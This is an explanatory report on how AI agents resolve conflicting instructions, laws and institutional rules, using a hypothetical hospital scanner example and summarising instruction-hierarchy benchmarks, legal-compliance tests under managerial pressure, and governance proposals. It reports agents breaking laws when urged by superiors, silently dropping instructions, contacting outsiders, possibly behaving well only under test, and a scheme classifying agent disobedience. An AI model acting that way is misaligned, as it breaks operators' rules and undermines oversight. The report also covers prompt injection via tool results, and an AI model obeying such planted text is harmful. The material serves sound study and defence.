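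Safety training caused some of the contact with outsiders. In the scenarios with wrongdoing, Mistral's rate of contact fell from 27.5% to 0.3% in a version without its refusal behaviour, although the rate for Llama 3.1 8B barely changed. Safety training apparently gave Mistral a rule about reporting harm but did not clearly rank it against the company's instructions.

### From two levels to twelve

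Leading models handle conflicts between two levels fairly well. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, 19 of them closed, on 2,323 such conflicts. In some, the user asked for something the system message prohibited, such as a particular word. In others, a tool result contained an instruction the user hadn't given, for instance in a product description or a support ticket.

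When instructions conflicted, models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time on average, and the user over the tool result 69.6% of the time. Their overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction in the tool results but followed the system message in 93.1% of conflicts with users. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override the system message, average compliance on a shared set of tasks rose from 78.3% to 93.2%.

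Real agents may face many more levels. A coding agent, for example, can receive guidelines from a company, a project, a folder and a tool, each with a different rank. Zhang and colleagues built ManyIH-Bench, a benchmark of 853 tasks, to test such cases. Every ranked instruction in the prompt carries a number, and the prompt opens with the rule that the lower number prevails. If two instructions have the same number, the later one prevails, as under the later-rule principle.

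Each of the 427 coding tasks contains 12 style instructions, with up to 12 levels of priority. One instruction might require two spaces of indentation, another four and a third tabs. On average, a coding task has about ten pairs of conflicting instructions and six instructions that should prevail. The other 426 tasks come from 46 practical agent applications and have up to seven levels. A model passes a task only if it follows every instruction that should prevail, and in the coding tasks the program also has to work.

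The benchmark has a second format, in which each instruction has a score and the larger score prevails. The percentages of tasks that seven of the tested models passed in each format were:

| Model | Numbered ranks (lower prevails) | Scores (larger prevails) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2 | 28.8 |
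| Kimi K2.5 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3 | 26.6 |

The two formats contain the same order of priority, so a model that only compared the numbers would do equally well with both. On the coding tasks alone, the change of format lowered the performance of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 by about eight percentage points each. Zhang and colleagues also shifted the priority scores by up to three points without changing their order. The result then changed, from pass to fail or the reverse, on 16.4% of GPT-5.4's coding tasks, though some of these changes may be due to variation between runs.

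One mistake fails the whole task, so a model that scores 40% may have resolved more than 40% of the conflicts correctly. Some failures are also unrelated to priority, because the model may overlook an instruction that conflicts with nothing, or the automatic check may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues estimate from human checks that a perfect model could score at least about 80%.

Three versions of the coding tasks separated the effect of priority from these other causes. All three required the model to satisfy the same number of instructions, but the easiest had six priority levels and no conflicts, while the hardest had 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points from the easiest version to the hardest, depending on the model, so ranking the instructions was difficult in itself.

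More reasoning improved performance up to a point. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning off and 60.9% at the high setting. The two Claude models, however, did worse with low reasoning than with none. With reasoning off, they worked through the conflicts in their replies, but at the low setting they stopped doing so.

All these results date from April 2026. OpenAI alone has released newer models since then, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the benchmark's low scores may understate what current models can do.

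### Position in the prompt

When a model doesn't follow its system message, the cause could be the message's role, its position at the start, or the words that label it as a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these possible causes. Their benchmark, WhoWins, has 1,080 scenarios with up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. In one scenario, instructions from an operator's policy, a configuration file, a user, a tool result and a saved memory note each call for a different way of writing field names, such as camelCase or snake_case. The researchers kept the wording fixed, changed only how each instruction reached the model, and scored the replies with ordinary software.

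They collected 1,887,356 scored replies from 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models belong to Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and OpenAI's gpt-oss family. The table gives the range within each family, counting only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions:

| Share of replies in which | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first of two instructions in one message prevails | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
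| The first of two instructions in separate messages prevails | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| An operator policy at the start prevails over a later message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| The model follows a declared order of priority | 51–77% | 51–99% | 92–94% |

When two instructions conflicted within one message, the first usually prevailed. When they were in separate messages, Qwen 3 models usually followed the later one, even if the earlier one was the operator's policy. If Hospital A's agent ran on such a model, it could easily obey a later message that required posting diagnoses, even though the system message forbade it. The order of sentences could also determine which of two conflicting rules in the system message the agent followed, which people drafting a hospital policy may not expect.

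OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank system and developer messages above user messages, which may explain why they favoured the operator. The comparison doesn't prove that training caused the difference, because the model families also use different message formats and there are only two gpt-oss models.

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator policy at the start prevailed less often as a real system message than as the same labelled text in a user message. The drop appeared in every model and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. Tool descriptions may be the cause, rather than the system role itself. The models' message formats put these descriptions in the same part of the prompt as the system message, and the drop didn't appear in formatting tasks, which came without tools.

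Stating the order helped some models much more than others. When every instruction had a number from 1 to 6 and lower numbers took priority, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the order 75.7% of the time with its thinking mode off and 95.4% with it on. Thinking helped all but the smallest Qwen models, but Laddha and colleagues used different sampling settings for the two modes, so thinking may not account for the entire gain.

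These percentages leave out replies that followed neither instruction. If such replies count as failures, no model kept even two levels in order in at least 95% of its usable replies. Qwen 3.5 27B with thinking had the best rate in the table, 98.5%, which falls to 87.1% by this stricter count. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from replies that followed neither instruction, which is less dangerous than obeying the wrong one.

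The models seldom mentioned that they had dropped an instruction. When two instructions conflicted, a keyword search found a warning or a hedge about the conflict in at most 2.9% of replies. Someone at Hospital A who read only the agent's replies would rarely learn that it had not followed a policy.

Laddha and colleagues tested no closed model, and most of their instructions were single lines that a language model wrote. McCauley and colleagues' results suggest that the best closed models would do better on two levels, but nobody has shown whether their choices depend as strongly on position.

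### Tests with laws and company policies

In the experiments so far, the conflicting instructions were visible in the prompt, but an agent at work may also break a law that nobody has mentioned. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 600 ordinary requests that they could fulfil by either following or breaking European Union law. The requests covered data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct. Software checked the agents' first actions against a list with legal citations.

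| Model | Lawful actions |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% |

Adding the text of the relevant articles and an instruction to comply made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model tested this way. The estimates are imprecise because the 600 requests are variations on only 60 originals, and in the worst category agents called the necessary tool in only about 30% of runs. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result suggests that putting a statute in an agent's prompt does not ensure that the agent will apply it. The agent also has to recognise that the statute covers the action it is considering.

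Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, tested agents under pressure from a superior. They used language models to turn legal and security texts, including the GDPR and China's data protection law, into 847 rules that software can check, and generated 4,128 scenarios from those rules. In a scenario, a chief executive might demand a salary report immediately. The benchmark, MAC-Bench, records every action an agent takes to reach a result, so it can detect skipped steps, such as a consent check.

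The twelve models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, two Claude models, two Gemini models and six open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. GPT-5's compliance rate was 99.1% without pressure and 35.2% under combined pressure from authority and urgency, when it completed 98.2% of its tasks. Under the same combined pressure, Claude 3 had the highest compliance rate, 52.1%, and completed 91.4% of its tasks. The compliance rate weights each violation by severity and averages over all runs, so it isn't the share of runs without violations.

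The gap between success and compliance comes partly from the design. Zhao and colleagues built the scenarios so that finishing the task would conflict with the rules, and an agent that refused to cut corners could fail the task. The figures show whether agents tend to favour the task or the rules when the two conflict, but not how often agents break the law in routine work.

The organisation of the agents also mattered. With GPT-4o as the model in every case, the results under pressure were:

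| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that alternates between reasoning and acting | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| Several agents that debate decisions | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Several agents with standard operating procedures | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| Several agents in a hierarchy | 96.8% | 38.5% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low compliance in the hierarchy to diffusion of responsibility. An agent that only has to write a database query may not detect that the whole plan breaks a privacy rule. This explanation is plausible, but the four arrangements come from different software packages, each with its own prompts, so the prompts could also explain the difference in compliance.

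Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, looked more closely at what makes an agent break a rule. Their agent recommends suppliers in a company chat, and its system message includes an environmental regulation that covers purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charges $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2.5, Nemotron 3 Super, MiniMax M2.7, Mistral Small 3.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GLM 4.7 Flash.

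When the prompt stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Some of them complied less often when the prompt added an unlikely fine of $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 100% to 34%, then returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely, while five models stayed at 100% throughout. The small fine equals the saving from the cheapest supplier, so when the fine is unlikely, breaking the rule costs less on average than complying. A well-known study of daycare centres found the same effect in people. Fining parents for late pickups led to more late pickups because parents treated the fine as a price.

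Instructions from inside the company had a stronger effect. Okamoto and colleagues tested each model with a manager's permission to use any supplier and four levels of fine. Compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine, although a manager cannot legally waive a state regulation. A deadline reduced compliance even more. When the prompt described the regulation in neutral terms and mentioned the small fine, an urgent request brought every model down to 9% compliance or less. Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of the user's request brought Qwen 3.5 back to 100%, but no other model rose above 45%.

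Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, but these averages include prompts under which choosing the cheap supplier was arguably lawful. In a third of the conditions, the prompt stated that certification was "not mandatory". The neutral wording, as the paper quotes it, mentions a regulation that covers such purchases but not what the regulation requires. An agent that chose the cheap supplier under those prompts may have misjudged an unclear rule, or may have been right that the purchase was allowed.

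These agents mentioned the regulation in their replies in 96% of 6,743 classified violations. Warnings were much rarer in WhoWins, probably because many of its tasks called for a file or a tool call, while the purchasing agent had to explain a recommendation in a chat. The share of violations in which the reply didn't mention the regulation ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% by model, and two of the most compliant models had the highest shares.

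### How small error rates add up

An agent that resolves almost every conflict correctly can still be unreliable over a day's work. If it gets each conflict right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of getting one conflict right | All of 10 right | All of 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
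| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A hospital agent that faces fifty conflicts a day and resolves 95% of them correctly would have a day without mistakes about once every two weeks. To have no mistakes on 95% of days, it would need to resolve about 99.9% of conflicts correctly.

The same arithmetic helps explain the low scores on ManyIH-Bench, where a coding task has about six instructions that should prevail. GPT-5.4's best result on these tasks was 60.9%, which is what a model would score if it followed each of six instructions independently 92% of the time. On the two-level conflicts tested by McCauley and colleagues, the same model succeeded 97.8% of the time. At that rate, it would follow all six instructions 88% of the time. Accumulated errors therefore account for part of the difference between the two benchmarks, but each decision also seems harder when there are more levels. The comparison is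 rough because the tasks differ and a program can also fail for reasons unrelated to style.

Real errors are seldom independent. Suppose an agent always misjudges one kind of conflict, which makes up 5% of all conflicts, and always resolves the rest correctly. It will make no mistakes in a hospital where that kind never comes up, and will fail every day in one where it comes up daily. The average across many hospitals is still 2.5 errors in every fifty conflicts, but the errors are concentrated in a few places. Such errors are easier to find by testing, but they do more harm if nobody tests for them.

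An error matters more if no one can reverse it. Staff can move a wrongly booked scan, but they can't make a diagnosis private again once the other hospitals have seen it.

### Checks outside the model

Since no model in these studies was reliable under all conditions, several of the researchers recommend checks that don't depend on the agent's own judgement. Okamoto and colleagues call for monitoring of every transaction, fixed software rules that detect violations, and human review of urgent requests. They also found that asking the agent to double-check its answer was a simple but partial remedy. Agents kept their lawful answers 80% to 100% of the time and changed many unlawful ones to lawful. GLM 4.7 Flash was an exception, and tended to abandon lawful answers and keep unlawful ones.

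An outside check can greatly reduce breaches. Suppose the booking agent gets 95% of conflicts right and a separate check stops nine out of ten of its errors. Only 0.5% of conflicts then end in a breach, and the chance of getting through fifty conflicts without one rises from 8% to 78%. This assumes that the check is equally good at catching every kind of error. A second language model might fail on the same cases as the agent, and would then miss the errors it was meant to catch.

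Ordinary software avoids that problem, but someone has to express the rule in terms the software can test. Okamoto and colleagues chose the rule in their purchasing experiment because software can easily test whether a supplier has the certificate. Lichkovski and colleagues likewise limited most of their agents' choices to fixed options so that a program could check them, and they acknowledge that this makes the tasks less like real work. The shared scanner board could have a similar filter that rejects any post with an entry in the "diagnosis" field unless the patient's consent is on file. The agent's ranking of its rules would then not affect whether such a post is accepted.

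An agent could still write "needs a scan before chemotherapy on Thursday" in the comments field. The filter would let this through, although any reader would learn that the patient is being treated for cancer. A stricter filter that blocked all medical words would also block lawful comments that staff need. Someone has to decide which phrases disclose health data, and the filter then applies that decision to every case, including cases that person never considered.

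In MAC-Bench, a language model read the laws and wrote the 847 rules, and for some rules another language model can judge whether the agent broke them. The people or programs that write such a check interpret the law once, so the agent doesn't have to interpret it for every booking. But if the first model misreads an article of the GDPR, the check will consistently approve breaches or punish lawful conduct.

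That is often an improvement, because a lawyer can review one written rule before anyone uses it but can't review every booking. The hospitals would gain most from fixed checks on acts that are easy to recognise and hard to undo, such as posting a diagnosis. Deciding whether Hospital B "is treating the patient" takes legal judgement, and a filter that did it automatically would hide that judgement in code. The filter could instead hold posts that depend on that decision until a person has reviewed them, as long as there are few enough that someone actually will.

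## Who should have authority over rules that agents make?

A filter on the scanner board can stop an agent from posting a diagnosis, but somebody has to write the filter and decide when to change it. If the hospitals write every rule, they have to foresee most of what their agents will run into. If they leave this to the agents, they may have to answer for rules that nobody on their staff has read. Some researchers want people to design the whole institution, some want agents to learn human norms well enough to fill gaps in the rules, and some would let agents make everyday rules within limits that people set.

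### People design the institution

The public rulebook in the Cournot market came from a broader theory that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out in a companion paper. They argue that a capable agent may acquire goals its developers never intended, and may behave well only while someone is testing it, so instructions inside the agent are a poor guarantee of its behaviour. An institution outside the agent doesn't depend on the agent's goals, because it makes breaches unprofitable. The condition for deterrence is the one from the Cournot market, assuming every breach is penalised: S > Δ, where S is the sanction and Δ is the most any agent can gain by breaking a rule while the others keep it.

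Outside rules may also be easier to check. Two agents that behave well separately may behave badly together, so anyone inspecting the agents would have to test every pair. A group of N agents has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for the booking agents and 719,400 for 1,200 agents. A rulebook has the same states and penalties however many agents it governs, so designers could verify it once. A regulator could also read it without access to any company's model.

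The condition S > Δ covers only an agent that breaks a rule alone, whereas colluding agents gain by breaking it together. That gain can grow with the group, so a penalty that deters three agents may not deter three hundred, and someone would have to recheck the rulebook as the group grew. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach moves the alignment problem from the agent's designer to the institution's designer. A rulebook with n states has up to n² possible transitions, each with its own trigger, penalty and duration, and the best combination varies by setting. They argue that people can inspect, attack and improve a public rulebook much more easily than goals hidden inside a model. That is a good reason to keep the rules outside the agents, but it doesn't settle who should write them.

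Designers can also rely on the division of work instead of penalties, as Waites does in *Artificial organisations* (2026). In this document-writing system, a Composer drafts the text, a Corroborator checks it against the sources, and a Critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. The software restricts what each agent can see. Over 474 rounds of drafting and review, the Corroborator detected fabricated content in 52% of drafts, and quality improved by 79% over an average of 4.3 revisions. When a task was impossible without inventing material, the system moved from fabricating towards honestly refusing, although nobody had instructed it to. Waites presents these results as grounds for a controlled study. Without one, it is unclear how much the separation of roles contributed, since a single agent that revised its own draft four times might also improve it.

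### Agents learn to follow human norms

No designer can write a rule for every situation an agent will meet. Employees deal with such gaps by asking what colleagues, customers or a court would accept. Researchers who build on Hadfield and Weingast's theory of third-party enforcement want agents to do the same. An agent with the necessary ability, which they call normative competence, notices disapproval and penalties, works out which acts caused them, and predicts how the community would judge something new.

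On this view, agents should also help to enforce human norms. Suppose a supplier saves 10 by ignoring a court order, and each customer that leaves in protest costs it 0.2. If all 100 of its customers would leave, it would lose 20, more than it saves. But if 60 of them hand their purchasing to agents that compare only price and quality, at most 40 leave, and the supplier loses at most 8, less than it saves. The agents have broken no rule, but they have weakened one that people enforced by choosing whom to buy from.

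In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that a society has shared goals with which anyone could align an agent. They argue that societies hold together despite deep disagreement because they have ways to prevent and resolve conflict, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. What is appropriate depends on context, so a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service agent should behave differently. Trying to align agents with a single set of values could let one group impose its values on the rest.

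They also think language models make this approach more practical. Safety researchers once worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot may throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. A language model can already distinguish the two, and people can simply tell it to behave as a human cleaner would.

However, an agent that predicts punishment accurately can also predict when a violation would go unseen. It may learn bad norms as readily as good ones, because a shared sense of appropriateness can stabilise harmful behaviour, as Leibo and colleagues note. For example, a new booking agent that saw the others skip requests without a diagnosis would learn to treat posting diagnoses as proper. Supporters reply that agents shouldn't rely only on the behaviour around them. They propose that agents enforce standards set by public bodies, whose members would be people chosen much as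 jurors are. These bodies would publish the standards and answer agents' questions while the agents work.

That division may be hard to maintain. Leibo and colleagues define a norm by a widespread pattern of approval and disapproval, which they think deliberate collective action can change but one individual can't. Thousands of copies of one model could change it without deliberating. If agents came to do most of the approving and disapproving in a market, they would be inferring norms that they had largely made themselves.

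### Agents make everyday rules within human limits

Törnberg wants people to decide what a group of agents is for and which risks it may take, but not to approve every step. He proposes seven principles for institutions that work this way and illustrates them with scientific publishing. The table applies the principles to the scanner, using invented rules.

| Principle | General idea | On the scanner |
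|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Those who use a shared resource help to maintain it | An agent that books urgent slots must also review other agents' urgent requests |
| Accountable authority | Those who judge others keep a record and face appeals | The coordinator logs its reasons for each refusal, and an independent reviewer hears appeals |
| Separate functions | Different kinds of judgement stay apart | One agent checks whether a request is complete, and another ranks its urgency |
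| Independent judgement | Reviewers don't all share the same errors | Agents on different models rate urgency before they see one another's ratings |
| Criticism and correction | Decisions stay open to challenge | If a rating proves wrong, the log flags later bookings that relied on it |
| Human direction | People set purposes and risks, and agents choose the means | The hospitals forbid disclosure without consent, and the agents decide the order of bookings |
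| Learning and adaptation | People watch the effects of rules and revise them | The hospitals review the agents' rules every month |

The principles can work against one another. Törnberg warns that credits for reviewing may produce superficial reviews, that authority based on past performance can concentrate power, and that open records can help agents coordinate without permission. He runs MoltJournal, a not-for-profit journal for research agents that implements five of the principles, so he has a stake in the approach.

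Following the sociologist Talcott Parsons, Ruan divides the work of a society into preserving values, integrating members, pursuing collective goals and securing resources. He ranks these functions in that order, so values constrain the community's norms, which constrain political decisions, which constrain economic activity. He compares this to a thermostat, which uses almost no energy but controls a powerful furnace. He splits each function into four, giving sixteen institutions, and splits each institution into four again, giving 64 items to look for. He found at most 19% of them in the OpenClaw ecosystem, based on public documents and yes-or-no judgements.

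Unlike a ranking of rules by legal source, his order puts legislation below both values and community norms, because legislation is a political decision. An agent that applied this order could set aside a statute that conflicted with its own idea of human values, so the order is safer as a guide for people who design institutions than as an instruction to agents.

Ruan considers the objection that hostile agents will treat any institution as an obstacle to bypass. He replies that his architecture specifies which institutions a society of agents needs and doesn't predict that agents will obey them, so enforcement should rely on incentives and cryptography rather than goodwill. His view of enforcement is similar to that of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, though he leaves more of the rule-making to agents.

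Deciding where everyday rules end is a harder problem for any such compromise. In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat distinguishes autonomy, the independence with which an agent performs its tasks, from agency, the power to set goals and boundaries. An agent that can change its own authorisations has gained some agency, even if its designers didn't intend it. Suppose the booking agents adopt the rule "an agent that misses two log entries can't vote for a month". This changes who makes the rules, even though it sounds like an everyday rule about logs. The hospitals could require a person to approve any rule that affects votes, permissions, penalties or access to data, and let other rules take effect without approval.

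Even that check can miss a gradual change. One agent-made rule might add the patient's age to urgent requests, a second the ward, and a third the referring department. If the hospitals had already approved each field for use on the board, none of the rules would trigger a review. Together, though, the fields could reveal a diagnosis, so reviewers would have to read the rules as a set.

### What the law says today

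A vote among agents has no legal force of its own. Donnat points out that law has to establish who can be a party to an agreement, what makes an agreement binding and who is accountable for it. Agents can't settle these matters by adopting a rule.

Agents' rules can still bind the people and organisations behind them. In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. So if the three hospitals had agreed to deal with one another electronically, a rule their agents adopted might bind the hospitals as a contract, provided it met the other requirements of contract law.

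Responsibility for harm also falls on people and organisations. Chaffer and colleagues cite an analysis that finds a principal can already be liable in three ways: for negligently selecting an agent, for negligently supervising it, or for the agent's acts if the principal had enough control over them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply equally well to a hospital that blamed its booking agent.

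If the hospitals were in the European Union, the GDPR would matter more than contract law. Under Article 26, organisations that jointly determine why and how they process personal data are joint controllers, and a patient can exercise her rights against each of them. The hospitals set up the board and let the agents use it, so they would be unwise to rely on the argument that the agents came up with sharing diagnoses and the hospitals never chose it.

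A rule that competitors' agents adopt may itself be unlawful. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices between businesses that restrict competition, including agreements to share markets, and makes prohibited agreements void. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits conspiracies in restraint of trade. Suppose the booking agents of three private clinics adopt a rule that each clinic takes only patients from its own district. The rule would divide the market, even though it would also save travel and fill slots efficiently.

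EU competition law allows a firm to adapt to what it sees its competitors do, so firms that merely react to one another, like those in the Cournot experiment, are a difficult case. A rule that agents proposed, voted on and stored in a shared log looks much more like an agreement. Writing rules down makes a group of agents easier to govern and would also give a competition authority better evidence.

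Existing law works less well when nobody can tell whose agent did what, a problem that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes as a "legal attribution gap". The paper proposes a new legal layer that would connect agents with courts, regulators and the police, and would register agents by extending digital identity laws. It argues that the companies that build agents should neither own nor operate this layer, because they would have a conflict of interest.

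Another option is to hold the agent itself liable. Chaffer and colleagues compare agents with ships, which maritime law has long treated as liable in their own right when their owners are distant or unknown. Such legal personality is a tool for enforcement and implies nothing about moral status. A claimant can seize and sell a ship, but an agent may own nothing, so the comparison works only if agents carry insurance or post a deposit.

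The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of September 2026 summarises practical steps from a workshop in Paris, which brought together 40 experts according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*. The memo recommends standard identifiers and registries for agents, tests of how agents behave with one another, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and channels for reporting incidents early. It also recommends using liability, insurance and procurement standards to reward responsible behaviour. Identifiers and incident reports matter most for agent-made rules, because a court can apply ordinary liability law once it knows which organisation stands behind each agent and what the agents did.

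### Disobedience as a signal for reform

When an agent breaks a rule, the agent may be cheating or the rule may be bad. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) want institutions to treat these cases differently. They define disobedience as an intentional breach and distinguish four types. The table illustrates these types, along with unintentional breaches, using invented examples.

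| Type | Example | Does the agent want others to notice? | Does it accept the sanction? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | It quietly labels a routine scan as urgent | No | No | Sanction, and an audit of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | It moves a booking without approval because a patient is deteriorating and no clinician answers | Indifferent | No | Record the breach but waive the sanction |
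| Civil disobedience | It openly refuses to post diagnoses, even with consent, and argues that an urgency score would do | Yes | Yes | Sanction, and a protest record for people who review the rule |
| Trolling | It floods the board with fake requests and boasts about it | Yes | Yes, since the sanction is the point | Sanction, with no access to the reform process |
| Unintentional breach | It never received the new rule | Indifferent | No | A milder response and clearer information |

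The proposed workflow has six steps:

1. The institution opens a case for every event it observes.
2. It works out which rules applied in that situation, after resolving any conflicts between them, and whether the agent broke one.
3. If evidence or the agent's reasons are missing, it tries to obtain them and records any change to the file.
4. If the agent offers a justification, the institution checks it against the evidence. A valid one can lead to a waiver, but the rule stays as it is.
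5. It assigns any other breach to exactly one type. If the signs of the other types are absent, it treats the breach as direct disobedience.
6. It applies the response for that type, and records any later reclassification openly.

A waived breach stays in the records as a breach. If the hospitals waived the approval rule forty times in a month, they would have good reason to rewrite it, even if no agent had objected.

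The second step depends on which rules take priority. If health-data law forbids posting a particular diagnosis and takes priority over the agents' rule, the agents' rule doesn't apply. An agent that refuses to post the diagnosis has then broken no rule and shouldn't have to present itself as a protester. Civil disobedience begins only when a rule applies and the agent objects to it. Slavkovik and colleagues assume a single system of norms, so they don't address what happens when several institutions disagree about which rule applied.

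They also describe how an agent might decide to protest. It compares its options in pairs, separately totalling the reasons for and against each one. In their example, a social media platform's ban on explicit content catches images that teach people to check for breast cancer. Breaking the ban openly is acceptable because the reasons for doing so total 8, which is at least as large as the total of 3 against. It is also required because the reasons against obeying total 5, which is larger than the total of 4 for obeying.

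These weights are only illustrative, and a small change could alter the result. If avoiding the sanction counted for one more point, the reasons for obeying would total 5 and the protest would no longer be required. Whoever sets the weights therefore strongly influences when agents disobey. Slavkovik and colleagues haven't tested any of this with real agents. They also assume that the institution never makes mistakes, and leave appeals to future work.

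### Telling a principled refusal from a self-serving breach

The workflow classifies a breach as civil disobedience if the agent declares that it is acting openly, gives a reason for changing the rule and says it accepts the sanction. A strategic agent can make the same declaration to excuse a self-serving breach. Suppose that 10 of 100 intentional breaches are principled and the other 90 are self-serving. If 9 of the principled breaches and 18 of the self-serving ones come with a full declaration, only 9 of the 27 apparent protests are sincere.

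A false declaration does limited damage because protesters receive the sanction anyway, so the agent gains only a review of the rule. But that review may be worth having if the rule deprives the agent's hospital of valuable slots. An owner could also run many copies that all lodge the same protest, so reviewers should count the principals behind the protests rather than the agents.

Accepting a sanction is good evidence of sincerity only when the sanction causes a real loss. It is weak evidence if the owner can easily replace the punished agent, or if the hospital gains more from the breach than it loses from the sanction. Reviewers can learn more from who benefits. If Hospital B's agent cites a principle when it refuses to give up a slot that earns B money, reviewers have some reason to doubt its sincerity. The refusal is more credible if B loses something by it, and if the agent breaks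 only the rule it objects to.

Reviewers can also test an agent in a way that isn't possible with people, by running it again on the same case with the hospitals' positions reversed. An agent that objects to a rule only when the rule hurts its own hospital is acting out of self-interest, or at least applying its principle selectively. Reviewers have to disguise the test well, because an agent that knows it is being tested could behave consistently only during the test.

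The hospitals can also limit what a mistaken protester can do. If an agent refuses to post a diagnosis and reports its objection, people can still overrule it, whereas an agent that deletes the other hospitals' posts has already acted on its own judgement. The hospitals could therefore allow every agent to refuse and report, but apply the full sanction to active breaches whatever the motive. This rule would sometimes be too strict, because doing nothing in an emergency can also cause irreversible harm, but the category of justified exceptions covers such cases.

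Slavkovik and colleagues leave whistleblowing out of the scheme because they consider it specific to privacy, and they note that a whistleblower, unlike a civil protester, can sometimes act anonymously. Whistleblowing is already a practical issue, since agents in tests by Keluskar and colleagues sometimes sent evidence of wrongdoing to outsiders. A hospital could let its agents report wrongdoing internally to a person outside the department concerned.

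### Speed, changed conditions and consent

The disagreement over authority depends partly on whether people can keep up with the agents. In the July 2026 incident that Törnberg describes, nobody could have supervised the agents' conventions by reading along, because spending ten seconds on each of the roughly 70,000 messages and files would have taken about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

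But rules don't have to change as fast as agents act. Agents can make thousands of bookings under a rule that people review once a month. The hospitals could delay each new agent-made rule by a day and let it expire after thirty days unless a person renewed it. They could also cap the number of new rules, because people couldn't review fifty proposals in a day. Automatic containment, as the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends, would deal with emergencies in the meantime. This weakens the case for giving agents wide powers just because they are fast, although in some markets a day's delay would make a rule worthless.

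Changed conditions are a more serious problem for rules that people fix in advance. In the public goods game, the rules found by search kept requiring full contributions after cooperation was no longer beneficial. The governance graph of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also stays fixed while agents operate, so it could fail in a similar way unless its designers noticed the problem and revised the graph. Agents that read current norms would adapt sooner, but they might adapt to a bad practice. Where mistakes could do serious harm, letting agents propose changes and people approve them seems the best compromise, because agents are usually the first to see that a rule has stopped working.

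Ruan argues that designers should build institutions now, before agents' social patterns become fixed, and Donnat warns that arrangements become hard to change once business models and software depend on them. But early designers know the least about how agents will behave, so early rules should be easy to replace. This is a reason to give them expiry dates and to avoid building them deep into shared software.

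A rule that adapts quickly and works well may still lack the consent of the people it affects. Törnberg holds that human authority over agents must itself be accountable to those people, so a company's approval isn't enough. The same concern applies to online platforms that set rules for visiting agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people should ordinarily be able to use a service through an agent they have authorised. Agents would have to disclose whom they act for and why. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents and justify restrictions by citing actual or reasonably expected harms.

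The rules for the scanner also affect patients, who have no agent on the board and no vote. The three hospitals can agree on how to share slots, and they can delegate that decision to their agents. But where the law requires a patient's own consent to disclosure, the hospitals and their agents cannot replace it, even if they all agree.

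## What would have to be shown before such institutions were relied on?

Even with every patient's consent, the hospitals would need evidence that the agents' rules work before putting the agents in charge of the scanner. "Reliable" is too vague to test, so the hospitals can split it into five claims and measure each one.

| Claim | Measure on the scanner |
|---|---|
| The agents' rules are valid under the rules above them | Share of agent-made rules in force that lawyers for the three hospitals, working separately, all find valid |
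| Agents resolve conflicts in the declared order | Share of staged conflicts in which an agent follows the higher rule, whatever the order and wording of the rules |
| Breaches lead to sanctions | Share of planted breaches that end in a sanction, and share of honest bookings that do |
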